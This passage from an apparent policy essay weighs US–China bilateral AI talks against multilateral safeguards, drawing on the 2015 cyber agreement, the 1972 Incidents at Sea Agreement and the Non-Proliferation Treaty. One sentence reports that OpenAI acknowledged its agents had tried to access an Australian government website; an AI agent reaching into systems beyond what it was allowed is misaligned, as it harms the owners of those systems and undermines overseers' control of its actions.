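Trump's position changed more. On 29 September, according to Rugaber and colleagues, he told reporters, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." By November he was saying that the US and China needed joint guardrails. If he meant it, he had accepted part of the case for common safeguards, at least with China.

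Past contacts between the United States and China are a reason for caution. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but did not hold a second under Biden. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way, since officials may be least willing to talk when they are angry or embarrassed.

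### Two powers or 193 states

The best argument for direct talks is that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. An agreement between them would cover nearly every frontier developer. The two governments can also move quickly. They went from considering a channel to agreeing on one within days, whereas UN members took 11 months to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue after deciding to have them.

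An agreement between two powers can also spread to other countries. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and the G20's leaders endorsed the same rule two months later. Chinese hacking seems to have fallen for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

The United States and the Soviet Union did better with the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which they negotiated in about eight months. It set specific written rules, such as a ban on simulated attacks on each other's ships, and the two navies met every year to review complaints. Captains could see when the other side broke a rule. An AI agreement could start with a rule whose violations are similarly visible, such as requiring each country to warn the other within a day of learning that agents from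 its territory had entered the other's systems. The victim would sometimes discover the break-in itself and could then check whether the warning had come.

But such a duty would not protect other countries. OpenAI acknowledged in September that its agents had tried to access an Australian government website, AFP reported. Australia has no seat in the US–China dialogue, and a promise to warn China would not oblige the US to warn Australia. The two powers could also agree on terms that suit them but harm others, such as restrictions on the open models that poorer countries use. Countries that face the risks have a good claim to a say in the rules, even if they have no frontier developers.

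Guterres wanted direct talks between the United States and China as well as common safeguards, tv3.lt reported.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty combined the two approaches. Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts in August 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons then won changes, including a conference every five years to review progress and a promise by all parties to pursue disarmament talks. The treaty was ready for signature by July 1968. These countries' influence was limited, since the nuclear powers still have not disarmed, but they got more than the superpowers first offered. Trump and Xi could start the same way by writing down what their "joint guardrails" are. They could then take the text to the G20 in 2027, where Britain will be seeking its Manchester Compact and other governments could ask for changes.
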